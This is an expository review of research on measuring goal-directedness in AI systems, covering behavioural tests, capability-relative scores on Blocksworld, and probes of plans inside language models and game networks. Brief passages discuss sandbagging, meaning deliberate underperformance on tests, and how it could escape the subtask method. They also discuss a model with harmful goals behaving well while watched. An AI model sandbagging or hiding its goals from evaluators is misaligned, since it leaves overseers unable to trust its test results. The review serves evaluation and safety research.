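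The objection therefore holds, but we can answer it without giving up the test. Suppose we widen the pipe, so that the rock would have to roll to a narrower stretch to stop the water, and record ten more steps. The rock stays where it is. Its moves are now best in only ten of the 20 steps, and the probability that it is an agent, rather than a device that ignores its surroundings, falls to about 1 in 185,000. The test needs records from conditions in which the goal and the reflex predict different actions. Kenton and colleagues create such conditions by changing the consequences of an action.

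Xu and Rivera describe a measure by Vanessa Kosoy that handles the rock differently. For a given goal, it takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the system and subtracts the length of the goal's description. "Stay put" is a very short program, so the rock scores low however well it blocks the pipe. The measure is impractical to compute because it takes the best result over all utility functions and all reference machines.

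Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse in the maze with a stone that wants cheese but cannot move, so random and optimal behaviour look the same. MEG gives the stone 0, but the agent-or-device test gives it 1/2, because the agent and device hypotheses both assign probability 1 to the only possible action. The 1/2 is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it would be wrong to read it as a moderate degree of agency.

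### Goals that fit any policy

A theorem about deterministic systems poses a further problem for the test. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, describe an agent by a goal and the environment it supposedly believes it is in, and prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some such pair. This is because one can always choose an environment in which any departure from the policy permanently ruins the chance of success. For example, a player that always goes left is optimal if it believes that going right would be fatal.

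Simon McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense" a no-go theorem and present it as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, which McGregor also co-authored. It does not refute the test, because Orseau and colleagues fix the environment and choose which goals to list. But it does mean that the test's ability to separate agents from devices depends on those choices and on the weights given to the goals. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), similarly notes that the empirical approach assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework cannot rank one attribution above another, and they doubt that it will often be useful to explain an agent by a belief that it must act exactly as it does.

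*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a test that does not compare predictions. A POMDP is an MDP in which the system sees only part of the state. The test interprets the system's internal states as beliefs about the hidden part, then checks whether they change as Bayes' rule requires and whether the system acts optimally given them. The test gives a yes-or-no answer and requires access to the system's internal states.

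### Policies that suit many sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera keep the comparison but replace the list of goals with random sampling. They regard a policy as goal-directed if it is near-optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which reward only a few states or transitions. A sparse reward usually obliges a policy to take steps that pay off only later. They sample policies in three ways:

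1. Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random in each state.
2. Uniform reward sampling draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every state or transition, then picks a near-optimal policy for those rewards.
3. Uniform sparsity sampling does the same but leaves most of the rewards at or near zero.

The goal-directedness G of a policy is the probability that one method of generating policies produces it, divided by the probability that a less goal-directed method does. G is therefore the same kind of odds as Orseau and colleagues' M_g / M_d, with random policies roughly standing in for devices.

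In the two-square task, G depends heavily on how rewards are assigned. Random sampling draws each of the four fixed rules with probability 1/4. If every combination of goal side and move gets its own random reward, each rule is optimal equally often, and G is 1 for all of them. If the reward depends only on the pay-off, G is 2 for the search player and 0 for the player that always goes left. If it depends only on the final square, the two scores swap.

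Nobody can list all reward functions in a larger environment, so Xu and Rivera estimate G with a classifier. They mix equal numbers of policies from two sampling methods and train the classifier to predict which method produced each one. If the classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from the more goal-directed method, then G = p / (1 − p) for that policy, so p = 0.9 means G = 9.

The first experiments used 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and four actions, where every action had a fixed result and every state had an action that stayed put. Half of the MDPs had policies that solved them for random rewards, and the other half had random policies. Policies scored as more goal-directed if they rarely stayed in the same state, which was the most useful clue, and if many other states were directly reachable along their path, which was the second most useful. A small neural network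 did no better than logistic regression.

The classifier had more trouble when the next state was random, because 10,000 reward functions then produced almost as many different optimal policies, which were hard to tell from random ones. With these features, Xu and Rivera also could not build an adequate classifier to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. The results in small MDPs therefore support the claim that optimal policies differ from random ones, but not the more specific claim about sparse rewards.

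### A search program in a taxi

Xu and Rivera also used Taxi-v3, a game with 500 states in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, which covered 1% of the states, and 50 on dense rewards. A classifier that used the structure of the game could tell the two groups apart. They then gave the classifier policies trained on the normal Taxi reward, and policies that ran a Monte-Carlo tree search of 1,000 iterations guided by those policies.

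Xu and Rivera expected the search policies to score higher, because researchers often cite tree search as an example of how a goal-directed system works internally. The classifier rated the search policies about as coherent as the policies that guided them, though with less confidence, and less accurate classifiers rated them lower. It also classed the normal Taxi policies as products of dense rewards, although delivering the passenger is a fairly sparse goal. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a taxi can earn its large reward only once, while a policy trained on random rewards can return to a good state indefinitely.

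In another check, which failed, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each normal policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings stayed about the same. They call the Taxi results inconclusive. The failed check is more worrying, since a measure of goal-directedness should fall when a system stops reaching its destination.

### Language models trained on sparse losses

For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced the sparse reward with a sparse loss, the error signal that training is meant to reduce. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token, and others from one or ten random tokens. They then used a classifier to estimate from the models' internal activations how sparse the training had been.

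The classifier correctly ordered models fine-tuned on a second set of mathematics problems, ranking the one-token models as the sparsest and the fully trained ones as the densest. Its accuracy was above 70% for the dense loss and about 66% for a model trained on preferences between whole answers, which provide one signal per text.

The analogy with sparse rewards is weak, however. In an MDP, a policy with a sparse reward must look several steps ahead, whereas a model trained on one token still gets immediate feedback on that token. The classifier may have detected only traces of the loss function, not goals. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier might be picking up quirks of their fine-tuning, and that they have not shown it works on other kinds of model.

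Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a classifier can find goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and fed the raw weights to a second classifier, which identified the task no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it. This is compatible with the LLaMA result, because activations from copies of a single pretrained model are much easier to compare than the weights of separate networks, but it is evidence against expecting one classifier to work across unrelated systems.

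Xu and Rivera recommend training classifiers on models from many datasets and stages of training, and eventually testing new models for goal-directedness in safety evaluations. They also speculate that ordinary pre-training, which gives feedback on every token, may produce capable models that are not goal-directed.

### What a game program or a language model would need

To run the agent-or-device test on a chess program, an analyst must know the best moves for each candidate goal, which is as hard here as it is for MEG. The device model is also a problem, because the grid formula gives all moves equal probability the first time a context occurs, and most chess positions in a game are new. A device that uses the whole position as its context would then predict moves no better than chance, so any competent player would count as an agent.

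A network that imitates the program would be a stronger device, but the result then depends on whether the length of its weights is counted. Suppose the network has 10 million weights of 8 bits each and predicts every move. In positions with 35 legal moves, it saves at most 5.1 bits per move compared with random choice, so it would need nearly 16 million moves to make up for the length of its weights. If that length is counted, the goal explains any realistic record of moves better than the network does, as Orseau and colleagues suggest for AlphaGo's policy network. If it is not counted, a copy of the program explains the moves better than any goal.

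The test is easier to run on a prompted language model in a small game. It needs only a record of observations and actions, so the analyst need not estimate the model's action probabilities. The list of goals should include the one in the prompt and some rivals, and the list of devices should include likely habits, such as repeating the last move or choosing the first option in the prompt. Pechon-Elkins and Chun came close to such a test when they compared each model's bluffing habit with strategic models. A constant ε may fit poorly, since a language model probably makes more mistakes in hard positions.

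Xu and Rivera's method would require near-optimal players for many random reward functions. In chess, this would mean retraining a program like AlphaZero for each function. In Taxi, an analyst could ask a language model for its move ten times in each of the 500 states, or 5,000 replies, and give the resulting table to the same classifier used for the search policies. Xu and Rivera instead gave the classifier the search policies' moves but LLaMA's activations, so the two sets of ratings are not comparable.

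No one appears to have published an agent-or-device posterior for a game program or a prompted language model, or a G score for a language model's moves. In more recent work, Arghal and colleagues assess a model's behaviour relative to its internal beliefs instead of comparing it with a reflex. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, treats the definition of an AI system's goals and beliefs as still to be worked out, and in the meantime points to the difficulty of the tasks that a system completes about half the time.

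## Goal-directedness measured relative to capability

A system can fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. The measures described so far can give a low score in either case. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two cases by defining goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

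### The ratio

Their score, GD, compares three average returns:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]).

R_π is the return the system's policy earns, and R_π₀ is the return of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. The maximum runs over every policy π* with the same relevant capabilities as the system. A score of 1 means the system did as well as its abilities allow, 0 means no better than random choice, and a negative score means worse than random. A score above 1 would mean the analyst had misjudged the system's abilities.

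An analyst can measure the numerator by running the system and a random player. The maximum in the denominator is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what a system would have done if it had fully used its abilities.

### Subtasks and simulation

Everitt and colleagues estimate the maximum using composite tasks that split into subtasks. They test a model on each subtask separately, then simulate a player that does each part of the composite task as well as the model did that part alone.

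Their tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that a model can measure, pick up and stack through text commands. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The prompt tells the model that the readings are noisy and that it may take as many as it likes. The four composite tasks are:

| Task | What the model must do | Subtasks |
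|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the highest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimate one block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible, and state the answer | List the possible divisions; calculate the height of the lower tower; pick the best division from a list |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers move by move | The Cognitive Effort subtasks, plus building a given pair of towers |
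| Combined | Do the same as in Plan and Execute, but with unknown heights | All five of the above |

In Plan and Execute, the environment also replaces the model's action with a random one 20% of the time and adds an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt to its reply 20% of the time.

The simulation for Information Gathering is the simplest. It takes the block heights from a real run and adds to each an error drawn from the model's results on the height-estimation subtask. The simulated player then stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. For example, if three blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.5 cm high and the errors are −0.2, −0.5 and +0.4 cm, the estimates are 8.8, 7.5 and 7.9 cm. The player therefore stacks the 9.0 and 7.5 cm blocks and gets a tower of 16.5 cm. The best possible tower is 17.0 cm, and two blocks chosen at random give 16.3 cm on average. Everitt and colleagues ran the simulation 10,000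 times for each setting and averaged the results.

For Cognitive Effort, the simulation draws the number of divisions that the model managed to list and generates that many at random. It adds the model's typical calculation error to the height of the lower tower in each division and keeps the division that seems best. It then moves some blocks between the towers to reproduce the mistakes the model made when picking from a list. For Plan and Execute, the simulation adds building mistakes in the same way.

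### What the eight models did

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Three came from Google DeepMind (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They ran each model 30 times on every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

Most models scored below 1 on some tasks, although several reached 1 on Cognitive Effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. These two seemed to score slightly below 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but they were close enough to 1 that Everitt and colleagues could not be certain.

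Many of the shortfalls came from taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring heights was only one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor pair of towers.

No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high GD because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers but no better than the other models at the full task, so their GD was lower.

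*GDM paper*, a short online commentary on the study, notes that the scores were already high, with Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. It calls the measure mostly saturated because a later model could hardly score higher than Claude 3.7 on these tasks. The scores may be high partly because the tasks leave little room to improve on random choice. With three blocks, the tallest two make a tower of 16.25 cm on average and a random pair makes one of 15 cm, so the scale from 0 to 1 covers only 1.25 cm. By a rough calculation, a model that measured each block only once would get about 90% of that difference.

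A model can also have a high GD despite a large relative loss. If it could come within 0.02 cm of the best tower but falls 0.08 cm short, it loses four times as much as it needs to, yet its GD with three blocks is still 0.95.

### Consistency, persistence and prompts

The models kept roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the tasks share an environment and several subtasks, so some consistency was likely. Everitt and colleagues say that a robust measure would ideally need hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

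They also compared GD with two tests of persistence. In one, the model builds a tower of 15 blocks that collapses at a certain height, and the model can then give up or start again. Models with higher GD were more willing to rebuild, except for the three Gemini models among the eight tested, so the result is modest support for GD as a measure.

The other test counts how many measurements a model takes when its only task is to estimate one block's height. Each extra measurement improves the estimate by less than the last, so the test resembles a progress ratio task in psychology, in which people must do more and more work for each further reward. The median number of measurements followed the order of GD, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean followed it much less closely, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command. The formula doesn't guarantee that the median and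 GD will agree, because a model that measures more on the subtask gets a higher estimate of its ability, which lowers its GD unless it also measures more in the larger task.

Prompts had a moderate effect. Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on Information Gathering, or told it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its towers and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its measuring ability would allow.

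Longer conversations could also explain a drop in performance on larger tasks, since language models often handle them worse than short ones. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the composite task, so length was not the main cause. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

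These results cover models from early 2025 and before. Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. No one appears to have published GD scores for later models. The most similar later study is by Arghal and colleagues, who start with standard capability tests because repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability. But they do not divide their model's performance by an estimate of what it could have achieved.

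### What subtask tests can miss

The method assumes that models use more of their ability on small subtasks than on large tasks. A model that holds back equally on both will look fully goal-directed, because holding back on the subtasks lowers the estimate of its ability. This limits how well the measure can detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, which *GDM paper* suggests as a use. An unexpectedly low GD could reveal sandbagging only if the model holds back more on a difficult task than on its subtasks.

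A low GD score can also come from poor planning ability rather than low effort, if a model can do each part of a task but can't see how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. But on the three tasks with two towers, some models needed a nudge in the prompt before they reliably understood that their first idea might not be the best, so the scores on those tasks reflect that help.

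A third difficulty is that a model may also be pursuing another goal. Developers train models to be harmless and sometimes to keep their answers short, and a model that measures a block only once may be following that training. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024) saw a stronger conflict when models ran a simulated business, described in their interim report *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*. GPT-4o earned more than GPT-3.5 Turbo on most tasks, but did poorly when the most profitable choice was illegal or went against the company's values. They suggest that its harmlessness training may be the cause. A low GD towards profit on such a task would be no reason to think the model lacked goals.

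Finally, *GDM paper* notes that the method needs tasks where an analyst can calculate performance on the whole task from performance on its parts. This is possible for stacking blocks but much harder for tasks like writing software.

### The two-square task

The two-square task has two parts, seeing which side the goal is on and moving to that side. An analyst could test the language model on each part by asking it to name the goal's side and by telling it to move to a named side. Suppose it always moves correctly when told where to go, but names the right side in only 80% of trials. With full use of its abilities it could then reach the goal 80% of the time, which is what it does in the full task:

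GD = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1.0.

If it names the right side in 95% of trials, it could reach the goal 95% of the time, and

GD = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.67.

The search player can always reach the goal and always does, so it scores 1.0.

| System | Reaches the goal | Could reach the goal | GD | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with limited ability | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
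| Language model with unused ability | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Search player | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

GD can therefore be the same for the language model and the search player even though their MEG scores differ. It can also differ between models with the same MEG score. The two language models described earlier both reach the goal 80% of the time and have the same MEG score. The one that misreads the board has a GD of 1.0, while the one that reads it perfectly but often moves at random has a GD of 0.6.

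The ratio needs a lot of data when the system's best possible performance is close to that of random choice. If the limited language model plays 30 rounds, the 95% range for its success rate is about 0.66 to 0.94. Dividing by a gap of only 0.3 gives a range for GD of about 0.5 to 1.5, even if the analyst knows the model's ability exactly.

### Full use of capabilities for a search player

In Blocksworld, a language model decides how many measurements to take, so taking too few can count as a lack of effort. In a search program, the operator usually sets the number of simulations per move. For such a program, "full use of capabilities" could mean the best play at that fixed budget, the best play at a larger budget, or perfect play.

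Tests of game programs against exact solutions show how much this matters. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo, a strong open-source Go program derived from AlphaZero, on endgame puzzles that an exact solver can solve. On 22 difficult puzzles, a weak version of its network found a correct move 40% of the time without search, 43.6% with 100 search simulations, and about 60% with 102,400. Most of these puzzles have only one or two correct moves, so the table treats random play as scoring zero.

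| Weak-network player | Success rate | GD at its own budget | GD at 102,400 simulations | GD against perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 40% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 100 simulations | 43.6% | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 102,400 simulations | about 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

More search doesn't always improve play. With KataGo's strong network, the success rate rose from 58.2% without search to 73.6% with 100 simulations, but began to fall as the search grew longer. In one puzzle, the program chose a winning move after about 1,600 simulations and later switched to a losing one. An analyst who used the longest search as the denominator could therefore give a shorter search a GD above 1. Everitt and colleagues' definition avoids this if the analyst takes the maximum over all permitted budgets.

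The choice of definition matters less when the program is close to perfect. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, on endgames with known solutions. In positions with a queen against a rook, its strong network made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions without search, and 46 with a search of 400 simulations. Even without search, the network preserved the correct result more than 99.7% of the time, so its GD should be close to 1 under any of the three definitions, unless random play is almost as good.

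The two-square task shows a stranger result. When the controls are reversed, a search player with only 20 simulations still presses the old button after somebody corrects its simulator, so it never reaches the goal. If its ability is whatever 20 simulations produce, then

GD = (0 − 0.5) / (0 − 0.5) = 1,

which is a full score for a player that always misses. If its ability is what 800 simulations would produce, its GD is (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1.

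None of the three definitions separates willingness from ability. With a fixed budget, the program's GD is almost guaranteed to be 1, though its rule for choosing moves can lower the score. For example, a player that sends 780 of 800 simulations to the right square and then picks a move in proportion to the counts has a GD of 0.95. With a larger budget, GD mainly measures the operator's decision to stop the search early. With perfect play as the standard, GD becomes rescaled performance, which Everitt and colleagues wanted to avoid. The fixed budget seems the most faithful to their definition, but we learn little about the program from the resulting score of 1. GD would be more informative for a program that sets its own search time, as many chess programs do when they play with a clock.

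Measuring capability on subtasks doesn't remove the problem. Go endgames split naturally into subtasks, since the exact solver treats each puzzle as a set of independent local battles. A researcher could test KataGo on each battle separately, use the results to predict how well it should play the whole board, and compare that with how it actually plays. But if KataGo fell short of the prediction, it would probably be because its search copes less well with many battles at once, and it would be odd to call that unwillingness.

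The analyst must also choose the right return. In one set of 345 positions, KataGo's strong network with 100 simulations always found a winning move, but it found the move with the largest local gain only 73.8% of the time. Its goal-directedness would be 1 if the return were winning and lower if it were local gain, but the lower score may only reflect that KataGo learned to win by any margin.

### Whether earlier measures confuse goal-directedness with performance

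Everitt and colleagues write that earlier approaches often equate goal-directedness with task performance and ignore differences in capability. They cite the MEG paper by MacDermott and colleagues, which Everitt also co-wrote, as an example.

The criticism is partly right. MEG considers goal-pursuing players at every level of competence and uses the one that best predicts the system. But the score still falls as mistakes make the system harder to predict, even if it could not have avoided them. Anyone who reads MEG as a measure of effort will therefore underrate weak systems that try hard.

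MacDermott and colleagues, however, present MEG as a measure of evidence, and for that purpose an erratic player should score lower. Someone who sees a player reach the goal 80% of the time has less reason to rule out chance than someone who sees it succeed every time, whatever the cause of the mistakes.

Arike and colleagues deliberately include competence in their measure. They define goal-directedness as a model's ability to steer the world towards an outcome, which comprises an intention to fulfil a goal and competence at fulfilling it. They consider competence more relevant to the threats they study, because an incompetent system with a harmful goal is less dangerous. In their business simulation, GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by exceeding its budget, while GPT-4o made fewer than one. Their score penalises GPT-3.5 Turbo for these errors, whereas GD would count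 only those the model was able to avoid.

One could also apply Everitt and colleagues' idea to MEG by dividing a system's score by that of the best policy its abilities allow. In the two-square task, a player that reaches the goal 95% of the time has an MEG score of 0.49 nats, so the language model with unused ability would get 0.19 / 0.49 = 0.39, compared with a GD of 0.67. The language model with limited ability would get 1 on both. Both ratios would equal 1 for models that use all of their ability, but they would differ on how far the others fall short, because MEG rises faster than the success rate as play approaches perfection.

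## Goals and plans inside game networks and language models

Everitt and colleagues test each ability separately, which is one way to tell a language model that misreads the board from one that reads it correctly but sometimes moves at random. Another way is to examine the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes in layers as it turns input into output. If the activations show that a model took the goal to be on the left, its move to the left was a mistake about the board, not a failure to pursue the goal. Arghal and colleagues give another reason to look inside a model. A system with harmful goals could behave well for as long as doing so served those goals.

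The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. For the two-square task, a researcher would run the model on many rounds, record its activations, and label each record with the goal's side. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and uses the sum to predict "left" or "right". Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions match the labels as often as possible, and the researcher then tests the probe on new rounds.

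A powerful probe may reach high accuracy by working out the answer from traces of the input, so researchers often compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on an untrained network. Because the network may also hold information that it never uses, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) counts a plan as real only if changing the activations so that the probe reads a different plan also changes what the network does.

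### GPT-OSS-20B against an optimal player

Arghal and colleagues placed GPT-OSS-20B in square grids with 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side. The walls ranged from none to a maze without loops. The model saw the whole grid as text, one token per square, and moved up, down, left or right. They dropped a version with hidden squares because the model kept backtracking and heading for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, did the same.

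The researchers used the A* search algorithm to find the shortest routes, then measured the share of the model's moves that were optimal. This accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without walls to 66.6% in mazes. It also fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. At a given size and wall density, however, distance affected accuracy only on the larger grids.

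They also estimated the model's action probabilities from repeated runs and measured their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the optimal policy, which is zero when the two policies are identical. Both the divergence and the entropy of the model's choices rose with grid size and wall density. The measure is a little harsh because the optimal policy divides its choices evenly among equally good moves, so a model that always takes the same one of two such moves has a divergence of 0.22 nats, out of a possible 0.69, even though it makes no mistakes.

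Next, they reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference in any measure (p-values for success rate and accuracy ranged from 0.18 to 0.95). They conclude that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

The null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistical test only checks whether the changes in score lean in one direction. If the original grids have goals on every side, rotating them all leaves the mix of goal positions the same. A model that played badly whenever the goal was to its left would then do better on some rotated grids and worse on others, and the test would probably find nothing. A more informative test would check whether scores differ more between a grid and its rotation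 than between two sets of runs on the same grid.

### A key that opens nothing

Three further grids contained a key. In one, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch the key first. It succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Another grid had a key but no door, so the key had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

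The last grid had two equally short routes with a key on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, while a model with no preference would collect it in about half. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key, but with about 100 runs in each condition this difference could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't fully suppress this association. The prompt may also contribute, since it explains at length what keys are for and stresses that the model must collect one before opening a door. The 75% figure would be easier to interpret with a baseline, because a random wrong move would often lead towards the key too. It also covers few moves, since only about 3% of moves on that grid were wrong. Still, the model picked up a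 useless key in 17% of runs, which shows that the stated goal is not the only influence on its behaviour.

### The model's map of the grid

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason and the last three after it finished. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every square produces a map of the grid as the model seems to represent it.

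A linear probe got 39.1% of squares right on 11 by 11 grids. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 75.7%, so the model seems to store the map in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probe found the goal's square 83–99% of the time, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess was less than two steps from the true position on average, even on the largest grids, but it was worse at finding walls.

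After the model reasoned, the map's accuracy dropped from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think the model's activations shift from representing the grid towards determining the next move.

They then used A* again, this time on the decoded maps, to see whether the model's moves made sense given what it seemed to believe:

| Side of grid | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the map |
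|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues therefore attribute a large part of the model's failures to a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behavioural scores miss this distinction, but the evidence for it is mixed. A map with the goal in the wrong place will make some wrong moves look right by accident, so the 58% needs to be compared with chance.

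At every grid size, the moves also fit the real grid better than they fit the map. If the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs, we would expect the reverse. Moves that were wrong on the map were right in the real grid 87% of the time on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest. The model therefore seems to use information about the grid that the probe misses.

Arghal and colleagues blame the blurring, because they had to pick one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did. But each extra candidate makes more moves count as optimal, so even a random player's score would rise.

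### The model's plans

A different probe predicted the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't infer later moves from earlier ones. The best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, but the probe got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases and all of the first seven in 3.8%.

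Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because routes through a grid often continue in a straight line, and a probe could exploit this by decoding only the first move and repeating it. The probe was probably not solving the grid on its own, since Arghal and colleagues found that a larger version did no better than the best one.

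Their last experiment tested whether the model uses this information. They took pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that different moves were best, and copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. Patching a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 runs, while patching all layers at once always did.

The all-layer result is weak evidence about maps or plans. Replacing every layer's activations at the tokens that describe the grid is close to showing the model the other grid, and any model that uses its input would respond to that. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and think the relevant information is spread over many layers. The decoded maps and plans correlate with the model's behaviour, but nobody has yet shown that they cause it.

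### Plans inside Sokoban networks

The evidence is stronger for networks that play Sokoban. The best-studied design is a small recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one move to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 values for every square of the board, and the network runs three rounds of computation before each move. It learns from reward alone and has no simulator to search in, so any planning must happen in its memory.

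Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe had only 160 parameters and was given the network's memory for just one square, yet it did far better than probes given the raw board. The predicted directions joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The network appeared to extend these routes from both ends and to replace a route when it turned out to be blocked.

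To test whether the routes affect the agent's behavior, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path, and 200 more where a box could. The network normally takes the short path. They added the probe's weights to the network's memory, marking the short path as "never" and the start of the long path as the way to go. In the last layer, this made the agent solve the level by its long path in 98.8% of attempts and send the box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random values of the same size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

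Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Changing the agent's memory redirected the box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried every other direction and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. A probe for the agent's own path also predicted well, but changing what it read redirected the agent in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% on the more generous count. A probe can evidently be accurate even when what it reads has little influence on the next move.

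They also looked for signs that the network compares several plans and picks the best. They found no representation of how good each plan was and concluded, with low confidence, that the network refines one plan instead of searching among many.

The same study found that, early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step slightly reduces its reward. The decoded plan improved faster during these loops than at comparable moments outside them, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. The agent seems to walk in circles to gain time to plan. Under a score that compares its moves with the shortest solution, every loop would count as a mistake. A language model, by contrast, can reason for thousands of tokens without using up a move.

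A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that probes were unnecessary because 59 of the network's 96 memory channels hold planned movements directly. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. Erasing the contents of these channels at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Rewriting the movement channels changed the agent's next action as intended in 88.1% of cases.

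They also traced part of the mechanism in the network's weights. Some weights start a route next to each box and target, and others extend it one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase it. When the researchers made the extending weights 1.4 times as strong, a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solved a 40 by 40 level. They studied one network in detail and found the same kinds of channels in four others.

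### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines tree search with a network that proposes moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network alone. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, each with a single winning line. The network handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles tokens, so they could examine what it stores at a given square.

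Their probe predicted the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. They then replaced the activations at the square where that future move would land with activations from a slightly altered board. On average, this reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%, more than three times the effect of the most influential unrelated square. Removing one of about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how information passes between squares, had a comparable effect in over 10% of puzzles.

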